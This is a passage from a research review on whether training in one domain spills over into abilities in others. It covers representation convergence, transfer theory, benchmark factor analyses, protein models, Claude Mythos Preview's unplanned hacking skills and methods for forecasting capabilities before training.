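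Three later studies disagree about how to interpret this similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that models can look more similar by chance as they get larger. Larger models represent each item with more numbers, which raises the chance level of some measures, and they have more layers, which gives researchers more pairs from which to pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues estimated both effects by shuffling the captions. After they corrected for these effects, the correlation between language ability and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities at once, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for a nearest-neighbor measure stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

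In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the pool of images and captions to 15 million, and agreement between vision and language models on the ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small pool, the nearest neighbor of a car may be any other car. In a huge one, the vision model's nearest neighbor can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption that names the same make. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept agreeing as the pool grew. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the upward trend.

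Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute much of the dispute to the measures. Ranking among the ten nearest items is far harder in a set of 15 million than in a set of 1,024, so at least part of the fall comes from the change of scale. They also found that the corrected CKA kept its upward trend when they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching pair, so whether models converge on the overall arrangement remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly notes that the measures compare different things, since neighbor lists record which items are close but not how close.

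All these results are consistent with vision and language models sharing broad categories. Shared categories might help a model recognize what a new kind of data is about, but they give little reason to expect detailed skills to transfer.

### Scientific models and unfamiliar inputs

Scientific models are closer to the specialist models relevant here. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Some process chemical formulas written as text and others the positions of atoms, yet their representations of small molecules were clearly related. Models that predicted a material's energy more accurately had representations more similar to those of the best model.

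Part of this similarity probably comes from the training data. Most of the models that take atomic positions as input had trained on the same collection of materials. Two models with nearly the same design differed a lot when one had trained on materials and the other on small molecules.

For molecules far from their training data, however, nearly all the models collapsed onto similar representations that held little information. The model examined in detail also made larger prediction errors on these molecules. By some measures, the models' representations were more similar for these molecules than for familiar ones, because they had all lost the same details. High similarity between two models' representations is therefore not evidence of transfer unless performance on the target improves too. The same caution applies to the overlap that Kareer and colleagues saw between representations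 of human and robot data after broader pretraining.

### What learning theory guarantees

Statistical learning theory quantifies the benefit of sharing features between tasks. Suppose that every task can be solved by computing the same set of features and then applying a small part specific to that task. Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) showed that when $t$ such tasks are learned together, each needs roughly $a + b/t$ examples, where $a$ is the number needed to learn the task's own part and $b$ is the number needed to learn the shared features. If $a$ is 100 and $b$ is a million, one task alone needs about a million examples, but a thousand tasks learned together need only about 1,100 each.

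Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (2016), proved bounds for a new task drawn at random from the same source as the earlier ones. One of their error terms shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{t}$, so under their bound, unlimited examples of a few tasks can't guarantee success on the next. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (2020), replaced random tasks with a measure of diversity, $\nu$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound is

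$$\text{excess error} \lesssim \frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C_H + tC_F}{S}} + \sqrt{\frac{C_F}{D_F}}$$

$S$ is the total number of source examples, and $D_F$ is the number of target examples. $C_H$ measures the complexity of the shared features, and $C_F$ measures the complexity of each task's task-specific part.

The diversity $\nu$ is small when the source tasks make little use of a feature that the target task might depend on. For example, learning about color would not help a model that is only trained to predict the weight of objects from their size, however many objects are in the training data. If $\nu$ is zero, the guarantee no longer holds, even with more source data of the same kind.

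These bounds don't lead to the exponents in the text-to-Python law. To see why, treat them as exact and assume that the shared features are far more complex than all the task-specific parts together. Setting the pretrained model's error equal to that of a model trained from scratch on $D_E$ examples then gives a formula that is not in any of the papers:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{D_E}} = \frac{1}{\nu\sqrt{S}} + \sqrt{\frac{C_F}{C_H D_F}}$$

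The complexity of the features and the amount of fine-tuning data appear only as the product $C_H D_F$. If complexity grows in proportion to model size, increasing model size tenfold has the same effect as increasing the fine-tuning data tenfold. In the text-to-Python law, a tenfold increase in model size had about the same effect as a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data.

The formula also gives the wrong reason for transfer to grow with model size. According to the bounds, a larger model is harder to train from scratch because it has more to learn, and a pretrained model also gets slightly worse with size. In the experiment, the pretrained models kept improving. The bounds assume that even the smallest model can represent the ideal features, so they leave out the most obvious advantage of a larger one. The bounds are also upper limits on error, and real models can do much better. They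 explain why a varied source should transfer further than a narrow one, but not how fast transfer should grow with model size.

### Thin coverage of the target

Hernandez and colleagues suggest a more geometric explanation, which they label speculative. It builds on a 2020 proposal by Sharma and Kaplan that realistic data lie on a surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions than the raw data, and that a network learns by fitting small regions of that surface. With $D$ examples on a surface of $d$ dimensions, the typical distance between neighboring examples shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$. In ten dimensions, halving that distance takes about a thousand times as much data, which would explain the slow power laws of ordinary training.

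In this picture, pretraining on English covers part of the surface for Python, but less densely than the same amount of Python would. If the coverage is 1 percent as dense, a billion characters of English cover that part as well as ten million characters of Python would. Any part of the surface that English doesn't cover at all would stay uncovered however long pretraining lasted, which is one way to interpret the transfer gap.

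The simplest geometric explanation doesn't account for growth with model size. A fixed English dataset covers the same points for a small model as for a large one, so the effective data transferred would be the same for both. To match the measured exponent of 0.38, larger models would have to get more coverage from the same text, perhaps because their more abstract features place English and Python examples closer together. The geometric explanation would then describe shared representations rather than identify a separate cause.

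### Spare capacity

The opposing explanation is that domains interfere with each other less in larger models. A small model that learns two domains has to use the same parameters for both, so an update that helps with one can undo progress on the other. A large model can assign different parameters to each. This reduces the interference and improves its results on both domains, even if they share no features and it learns nothing from one that helps with the other.

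Several findings fit this explanation. Pretraining on English hurt only the smallest models when Python data was plentiful, and languages that interfere with each other did so less in larger models. In the competition law for speech and text, all the growth in transfer with model size comes from reduced interference.

But spare capacity alone can only reduce a harmful effect to zero. The jointly trained model of speech and text did better than two separate models, so at least some of the benefit must come from sharing. Fading interference also doesn't explain why languages that already helped each other did so slightly more in larger models. Longpre and colleagues found that the difference between helpful and harmful pairs appeared early in training and then stayed about the same, which suggests that it depends mostly on the languages themselves. The influence results also suggest that spare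 capacity is not the full explanation, since a model that used its extra capacity to separate languages should show less influence of English on Korean as it grew.

The two accounts are compatible. A larger model could share whatever is useful across domains and keep the rest separate. The trend for any pair of domains would then depend on how much they have in common.

### Predictions for a specialist

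The accounts lead to different forecasts for a model trained on one narrow source, because it has no second domain to interfere with until someone fine-tunes it.

| Account | Spillover before any target training | Benefit after fine-tuning on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Shared representations | Grows with size if the source requires many different skills | Grows, because the new domain can reuse more features |
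| Learning theory | No guarantee, because the target's own part is still missing | Depends on how varied the source is, and size alone is no help |
| Thin coverage | Limited to the part of the target that the source reaches | Largest in that part, with a gap elsewhere |
| Spare capacity | No growth with size | Less harm from pretraining in larger models, but no added benefit |

Huh and colleagues restrict their argument for the Platonic hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks. They say that special-purpose systems might find shortcuts that have little to do with a general model of reality. Their derivation also requires the two kinds of data to record the same events, which a photograph and its caption roughly do, but a genome and an English novel don't.

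Results on narrow models don't clearly favor one account. The genome model Evo2 got better at inferring rules as it grew, which fits the shared-representations account, but then levelled off. In the chess experiments, larger models benefited no more from the rest of the data than smaller models did when compared at equal loss. The chess result fits accounts in which the content of the source data matters more than model size.

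Researchers could test whether sharing or spare capacity explains the growth in transfer by fine-tuning specialist models of several sizes on a target domain. They would then switch off the features in each model that are active on both source and target data. If sharing drives the growth, larger models should lose more of their advantage over models trained from scratch. If larger models instead use their spare capacity to keep the domains apart, switching off the few features still in common should make less difference as size increases.

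## What comparisons of released models show

Testing these explanations would take new training runs, which most researchers can't afford. Comparing existing models costs far less, but other people trained those models for other purposes, so model size, data and training method usually change together from one model to the next. Many developers also keep their data secret.

### One factor behind most benchmark scores

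Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also found strong positive correlations, using 14 benchmarks and 39 models from 2019 to 2025. It borrows its approach from psychology, where "general intelligence" refers to correlations between people's abilities.

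Researchers usually summarize such scores with principal component analysis. This replaces a long list of scores with a few weighted sums, called components, that preserve as much as possible of the differences between models. Ruan applied it to 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, mathematics, programming and languages other than English. The analysis assumes that

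$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i \cdot S_m, \qquad S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

Here $B_{i,m}$ is model $m$'s result on benchmark $i$, $S_m$ is the model's short list of component values, and $\gamma_i$ is the benchmark's weight on each component. $C_m$ is the model's training compute, and $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ are constants for its family. All families share the same components and differ only in how efficiently they convert compute into those components.

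In Ruan's analysis, the first component is a weighted average of all eight benchmarks and explained nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores. The second gives most weight to mathematics and code, and the third to programming. Ruan also cites earlier analyses by Ilić and by Burnell and colleagues, which used other collections of tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses benchmarks created since 2023, and its first component explained only about half the variation.

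| Analysis | Share explained by one factor | Share explained by three factors |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić | 85% | Not given |
| Burnell and colleagues | Not given | 82% |
| Ruan | Nearly 80% | About 97% |
| Epoch AI | About 50% | Not given |

The shares depend heavily on which models and tests are analyzed, so none of them is a general measure of how closely abilities are linked. But all of these studies found that a few factors account for much of the variation.

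### Why a common factor is weak evidence of transfer

Scores in different domains would rise together if training in one domain helped with all the others, but also if nothing transferred and developers enlarged the data for every domain at once. A company with a larger budget usually buys more compute and collects more text, code and mathematics problems.

A simple calculation, which is not in any of these papers, shows how large a common factor can appear without any transfer. Suppose a model's score in each domain depends only on the logarithm of the training it received in that domain. If every pair of $K$ benchmarks has the same correlation $\rho$, the first component explains this share of the variance:

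$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\rho}{K}$$

For the first component to explain 80 percent of the variance across eight benchmarks, the correlation between benchmarks must be 0.77. Differences in total budget can produce that correlation even if no domain helps any other, provided that budgets vary about 1.8 times as much, on a logarithmic scale, as the way developers divide them between domains. For example, budgets might typically lie a factor of 10 above or below the average, while spending on a given domain typically lies a factor of 3.5 above or below its expected share.

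Epoch AI cautions that comparing models released years apart inflates correlations between benchmarks, because such models perform differently on almost any task.

Ruan found that within each model family the first component rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an $R^2$ above 0.9. Comparing models within a family removes differences between developers. The main difficulty remains that a family's training data usually cover all the tested domains, so its larger models can improve in each one by learning it directly rather than through spillover.

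One of the families, StarCoder, was trained specifically on code, and its first component also rose with compute. The rise may reflect spillover from code to general ability, but the component is an average that includes programming and mathematics tests, so it could rise even if StarCoder's larger models had improved only at those. Separate scores on the other benchmarks would be better evidence, although the English in source files could also have contributed to any gains there.

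Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models that score high on it are good at tasks such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models had the five highest values. OpenAI's models had the five lowest. Epoch AI interprets this to mean that Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and that its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without separate investment.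 However, the component is only borderline significant, and a preference for certain kinds of data would produce the same pattern even if there were substantial transfer between domains.

Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialized training data stronger evidence for the contingent world, but developers might spend the money even if that training also transferred well. A better test would check whether scores on a very unusual benchmark follow the common factor. Outsiders can't easily design such a benchmark because they don't know what the models saw in training.

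### Protein models

Families of specialist models avoid part of this problem, because a developer who trains several sizes on the same protein sequences has not added mathematics or code to the larger models' training data. *Feature Reuse and Scaling* (Li, Amini and colleagues, 2024) used two such families, ESM and CARP, to test whether larger models transfer better to other tasks in biology. The models had 38 million to 650 million parameters and had learned to fill in hidden amino acids, the units that make up a protein.

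In 370 experiments, Li and colleagues froze each model and trained a linear predictor on its representations of proteins. For comparison, they trained the same predictor on the raw sequences, on the output of untrained networks, and on the output of networks whose trained parameters they had shuffled. They counted a task as aligned with pretraining only if the pretrained model outperformed all of these baselines and its advantage grew as pretraining improved. They checked for that growth across larger models, deeper layers and, for CARP, later snapshots from the same training run.

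| Prediction task | Does pretraining help? | Do larger models do better? | Do deeper layers and later snapshots do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local folding pattern (three test sets) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Location in the cell, melting temperature, and one test of virus mutations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two tests of mutations in a binding protein | Yes | No | No |

Pretraining did not help on two further tests, which required predictions for proteins with more mutations than those in the training set. Only the folding pattern met the full definition.

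For two of the three tasks in the middle row, untrained networks also did better as they got larger, and by similar proportions. A larger network turns each protein into a longer list of numbers, and some of those numbers can be useful by chance. Much of what looked like growing transfer may therefore have had nothing to do with what the models had learned. Most of the transfer studies described so far did not use untrained networks as a control.

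On tasks where pretraining helped, the largest gains came from the first three to five layers, even in models with more than thirty. Li and colleagues infer that most of the parameters serve the pretraining task and that few of the learned features are useful for both pretraining and the downstream tasks. This suggests that a specialized model could stay narrow as it grows by using the extra capacity for its own subject.

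Full fine-tuning usually scored better than the linear predictors and might show a different trend with size. Li and colleagues also chose their cut-offs for growth arbitrarily, because they could not practically retrain the models to estimate the error. All the tasks concern proteins, so the study tests transfer only between closely related domains. Even there, it found no steady growth for most tasks, which makes it hard to assume growth between more distant domains.

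Vieira, Handojo and Wilke (2025) later extended the range of sizes in *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets*. They compared ESM-style models, including one with 15 billion parameters, and found that larger models did not necessarily do better than smaller ones. They note that this may be because the developers of ESM-2 did not train its larger models on more data. Keeping the data fixed makes the comparison cleaner, but it may also prevent the largest models from benefiting from their size.

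In *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that beyond a certain size, models get worse at predicting fitness, which is how well a protein works. Researchers can estimate a mutation's effect on fitness from the probability that a model gives to the mutated sequence. This requires no fitness measurements for training, so it is close to a pure test of spillover. Hou, Liu and colleagues found that model size, training data and chance can all push the predicted probabilities away from real fitness.

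A protein model learns which sequences are common in nature. This overlaps with judging fitness, because common sequences mostly work. But a sequence can also be rare because few species have it or because databases contain few examples of those species. A model that learns such details can get worse at judging fitness even as it gets better at predicting which sequences are common.

### Claude Mythos Preview

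Reports of abilities that developers did not plan are a different kind of evidence. The most prominent case is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, but did not release to the public. The model can find security flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make software do something its owner has not allowed. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

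"We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," Anthropic wrote in a post quoted by the news site Claw Times. The company attributed them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. By this account, the capabilities count as spillover.

The statement rules out training aimed at hacking, but not exposure to hacking in the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes that data only as a mix of public internet content, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Such a mix very likely includes security advisories, discussions of past attacks and code changes that fix security flaws. Nobody outside Anthropic can search the data for this material the way Radford and colleagues searched GPT-2's training text for French.

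The size of the improvement depends on which skill one measures. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, so it reached in April a level the trend predicted for about November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Models were already improving steadily on these skills, so Mythos Preview was an unusually large step in that trend rather than the sudden appearance of a new ability.

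As with the robot tasks, coarse scoring can make the step look more abrupt than it was. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded about ten times as often as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on one benchmark of complete exploits. On another benchmark, which scores 16 separate capabilities on the way to a complete exploit, every tested model could trigger the flaws, and Opus 4.6 had already made some progress beyond that.

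Epoch AI considers the gain in finding flaws unclear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners and other organizations up to $100 million in usage credits, so much of the increase could reflect more searching rather than an improved ability to find flaws. When the maintainers of curl, heavily checked networking software, tried the model, it found one minor flaw. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter.

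### Hacking is close to coding

A security flaw is usually an ordinary programming mistake that an attacker can exploit. For example, a program might copy a user's input into a block of memory without checking that it fits. To find this mistake, a model has to follow the data through the code and work out what happens when the input is longer than the programmer expected. Debugging takes the same steps. An exploit is itself a program, so the model can run, check and correct it like any other.

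Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* also argues that a model able to understand and change complex software can find its weaknesses. Transfer from coding to hacking is therefore closer to transfer from C# to Java than from English to Python. It gives little reason to expect that getting better at coding would improve a model's knowledge of a fact-heavy subject such as virology.

Coding ability may be able to improve without an equal gain in hacking ability, even though the two are closely related. According to The Decoder, Anthropic tried to hold back certain hacking skills while training Claude Opus 4.7, and the model still made large gains in coding. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, reads its system card as showing hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, although the model is better overall. If he is right, a developer can at least partly separate the two abilities.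 But the comparison doesn't include a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the restriction, so we don't know how much its hacking would otherwise have improved along with its coding.

### From single cases to a rate

If Anthropic's account is right, this one case shows that spillover happens in frontier models and can matter. The company changed its release plans largely because of an ability it says it did not train for.

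To estimate how often untrained abilities improve, we would also need to know how many did not. People report striking gains but don't publish lists of subjects in which a new model stayed as weak as the last one. Even a developer's own test results mostly cover subjects that it or its customers care about, and it is likely to train for those.

The effect of model size is even harder to infer from a single release. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Mythos Preview fits the existing trend after accounting for its larger size and the time that had passed. In the system card, Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers, but doesn't say what those advances were. Both explanations could be true, but the card's account of the training process doesn't include a parameter count that would help separate them.

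The system card also shows that other abilities improved along with hacking. Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as it had before, depending on where the periods are divided. Anthropic warns that this result is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks and that few of them are hard enough for the new model. The broad improvement fits the claim that hacking followed from general ability, but it would also appear if Anthropic had improved its data for many domains at once, including security.

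Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations by training smaller models of several sizes on the same mix, with and without the security material, and comparing their hacking skills. Rathi and Radford used this kind of filtering with medicine. The comparison would also show whether any hacking ability that remained after filtering grew with model size.

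## Tests of forecasting out-of-domain abilities before training

Someone deciding whether to train a model has to forecast its abilities from smaller models. The easiest thing to forecast is the loss on a target domain chosen in advance. A test score in that domain is harder to forecast, and the hardest task is to name a domain in which the model will gain an ability that nobody has yet thought to test for.

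A close fit to past runs is weak evidence that a formula can forecast accurately. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used the first 80,000 steps of training to predict accuracy after 1.4 million steps. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a description of an everyday scene, all the formulas compared fit those early steps with an $R^2$ above 0.9. But the formula based on loss missed the final accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, while the one based on the paper's own measure missed it by 0.3.

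Predicting larger models that were left out of the fit is more informative. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* does this for a law that covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning. It leaves out every run of one model size, refits the law and predicts the missing runs. The paper treats its error in predicting the largest models, which have 680 million parameters, as the minimum to expect in its forecasts for models with 1 and 2 billion parameters.

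### Predicting loss on a chosen domain

Longpre and colleagues tested their multilingual law and several older ones on results held out from fitting. In separate tests, they held out a random fifth of the results, two model sizes including the largest, the runs with the most tokens, the runs with the most compute, and the more complex mixtures of languages. The table gives the $R^2$ on the held-out results.

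| Law | Random fifth | Model sizes | Most tokens | Most compute | New mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Models trained on one language* | | | | | |
| Chinchilla | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.90 | – |
| Older law that discounts repeated text | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.88 | – |
| ATLAS | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.88 | – |
| *Models trained on several languages* | | | | | |
| Chinchilla | 0.64 | −0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
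| Older multilingual law | 0.67 | −0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| ATLAS | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The Chinchilla formula looks slightly better than ATLAS on a random fifth of the single-language results but is much worse on model sizes left out of the fit. With several languages, both older laws predict the loss at those sizes less accurately than guessing the average would. ATLAS is clearly the best of these laws for forecasting, although the test on model sizes extrapolates only about twofold.

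ATLAS did worst on new mixtures, the closest of these tests to forecasting a new specialist. Even for that test, the fit included runs on single languages, pairs and one mixture of 420 languages. The formula's constants also come from measured losses in each target language, so it can't make forecasts for an untested language.

Barnett tested his formula by fitting it to runs below a cut-off in pretraining and fine-tuning data, then predicting the runs above it. He repeated this for many cut-offs. He reports the result only for the fictional encyclopedia, where the typical error was about 0.13. If that is in units of loss, it is about half the improvement that his formula predicts from ten times as much fine-tuning text. This error also appears to be the best result from 35 combinations of fitting settings, whereas a forecaster would have to choose the settings in advance.

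A version of the formula without the floor $E$ predicted equally well, so the test supports the formula's overall shape but not the particular gaps Barnett estimated, which depend on the floor. All his runs used the same model, so he could not test the formula's predictions on a larger held-out model.

### Predicting one loss from another

A more direct approach is to look for a relation between a model's loss on its own training domain and its loss elsewhere. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that one curve describes this relation well:

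$$L_{\text{target}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{source}} - E_{\text{source}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{target}\,|\,\text{source}}$$

$E_{\text{source}}$ is the floor for the source loss. The last term is the target loss that an ideal model with unlimited source data would still have. The exponent $\kappa$ determines whether the target loss falls mostly early or mostly late as the source loss approaches its floor. Suppose that $K$ is 1 and the source loss starts 1 above its floor. If $\kappa$ is 2, the first half of the drop in source loss lowers the target loss by 0.75 and the second half lowers it by only 0.25. If $\kappa$ is 0.5, the first half lowers it by 0.29 and the second by 0.71.

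Models trained on web text with little or no code followed the first pattern when tested on code, so further progress in English helped less and less with code. Most multiple-choice tests followed the second pattern. For many pairs of datasets, the remaining loss was well above what training on the target could achieve, even when both datasets were broad mixtures of text.

To test forecasts, Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 88 small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, on each of six datasets. They also trained one 3.3-billion-parameter model on each dataset, using 20 times the compute of the largest small run. They then predicted each large model's loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, using only eight of the small models trained on the same dataset. Two of the methods also used models trained on a reference dataset, FineWeb-Edu, including its 3.3-billion-parameter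 model. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the actual loss.

| Test | Better of the two methods with reference models | Curve fitted to compute, small models only | Assuming the same loss as the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.2% | 1.7% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 10.2% | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| MMLU exam questions, humanities | 2.8% | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| MMLU exam questions, science and mathematics | 6.4% | 5.9% | 11.5% |

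The first column is too optimistic as a guide for a developer, who would have to choose between the two methods beforehand. On the humanities questions, the other method was off by 23 percent. Both methods also need an existing model as large as the planned one, which a developer training the largest model yet would not have. The second column is a fairer guide, and its errors are only slightly larger.

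One of the datasets, StarCoder, is all source code, so the experiment includes code specialists tested on questions in English. This is close to the forecast that a safety evaluator would want, but the table averages their errors with those for four other datasets. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also suggest that losses on such different data might be related partly because the code contains some English and the English contains some code. They expect forecasts beyond the 20-fold range to fail mainly because the floors are hard to estimate.

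In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test what changes the curve. Training data mattered far more than any other factor tested. After about 8 billion tokens, a 417-million-parameter transformer trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 2.24 on the correct answers to MMLU questions, compared with 5.33 for one trained on C4, another collection of web text. For Mamba, a very different kind of network of about the same size, the losses were 2.14 and 5.04.

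Model size had almost no effect on the curve. A larger model did better on the target only insofar as it had a lower loss on its own training data, much as in the chess experiments that compared models at equal loss. If this holds for specialist models, a developer can trace the curve by training small models on the planned specialist's data. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues fitted curves to existing results instead of forecasting the results of larger models, and they only used models trained on broad collections of text.

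### Forecasting a corpus without training on it

Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, try to predict the scaling law for a new corpus from the law for an old one. They treat the new corpus as a version of the old one that has lost some information. If a share $\rho$ of the useful information remains, the loss is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,\rho^{-\nu} + c\,(1-\rho)^{\mu}$$

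A lower $\rho$ makes each token less useful and also raises the floor. The estimate of $\rho$ for hospital discharge summaries, 0.54, came from measuring how much further the compression program gzip could shrink them than web text. With this value, the law for web text predicted a data exponent of 0.3212 for the summaries. Fitting the law to actual training runs gave 0.3254, so the prediction was off by 1.3 percent.

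The predicted floor was much less accurate, at 4.00 compared with a fitted value of 4.41. At a billion tokens, the error in the exponent changes the data term by about 9 percent, or 0.05 if that term is 0.5. The error in the floor shifts the predicted loss by 0.41 at any amount of data. Han, Saria and colleagues emphasize that they predict exponents to within 3 percent, but that figure is a poor guide to how accurately they predict loss. In three further tests, which added noise to hospital measurements, the predicted exponents were off by 2.9 to 5.5 percent.

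These forecasts also concern direct training, predicting how a model trained on discharge summaries will improve, not how well a model trained on web text will handle them. Such a forecast could be the benchmark for judging a specialist's shortfall, but it can't predict spillover. Han, Saria and colleagues warn that their assumptions become "increasingly tenuous" for unrelated kinds of data, such as ordinary text and source code.

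### Why test scores are harder to predict

A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2 percent and the most likely wrong answer 1 percent, with the rest going to words that are not among the options. A larger model gives them 4 and 5 percent. The larger model's loss on the correct answer is lower, at 3.22 instead of 3.91, but it gets the question wrong.

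In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely test scores follow training compute in five model families and twelve sets of tests. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of questions. That share fell to 40 percent when they measured the correct answer's probability relative to the other options, and it was lower still for accuracy. The Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the model's probabilities, did not restore the correlation. They suggest that forecasters would also need to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers.

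*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39 percent). On the rest, it worsened with scale, reversed direction, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend. These categories reflect how well curves fit, so the share of tasks with accurate forecasts for larger models could be lower.

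Small differences in method also changed the results. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer choices. The results also depended on the text used to measure loss. When researchers measured loss on web text, models trained on one web collection seemed to reach a given score on reading questions sooner than models trained on another, but when they measured it on code, the same models seemed to reach it later. Anyone forecasting spillover would also have to choose which loss to start from.

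Forecasts may be more reliable for a developer who trains all the pilot models in the same way. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also describes scaling laws for test scores as noisier than those for loss, but cites work by Krajewski and colleagues in which accuracy often followed simple power laws in compute under controlled conditions.

Other researchers use more information than the average loss. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast a model's future accuracy from its past scores and the probabilities it assigns to individual tokens. The measure that worked well on HellaSwag in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* uses expert solutions to the target task. It also worked best on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, but a simpler predictor did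 slightly better on two other tests. Those forecasts were for 18 times as many training steps, not for larger models. Both methods need scores or solutions from the target task, so neither can identify a task the forecaster has not thought of.

### Forecasting when a score will rise above chance

When every pilot model scores at chance, their scores contain almost no information about when larger models will improve. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get some. Fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models rise above chance, and more fine-tuning data extends this to weaker models still. They modelled the score as

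$$\text{score} = A\,\max\big(E(D) - L,\ 0\big) + B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Here $L$ is the model's pretraining loss, $B$ is the score from guessing, and $E(D)$ is the loss at which the score of models fine-tuned on $D$ examples starts to rise. Fine-tuning on many amounts of data made it possible to fit $E(D)$ and extrapolate it to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

Snell and colleagues fitted the law to snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the better snapshots to see how early a forecast could succeed. Forecasts worked with up to 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model for MMLU and 3.9 times less for school mathematics problems, but only 2.3 times less for judging grammar and 1.9 times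 less for CommonsenseQA. They contrast this with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which covered a thousandfold range of compute on tasks where smaller models already did better than chance.

Snell and colleagues also forecast how large a model in Meta's LLaMA 2 family would need to be to start solving the difficult programming problems in a test called APPS. All three available models, including the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved almost none. They predicted that success would begin at a loss about 0.15 below the largest model's, which they translated into about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. On that curve, an error of 0.1 in loss would mean more than a twofold error in model size. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check the forecast against.

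All these models had broad pretraining, and Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up the learning of a new ability or brings out one the model already has. If it mostly brings out existing abilities, the method may work less well for specialist models.

### A worked forecast for a specialist

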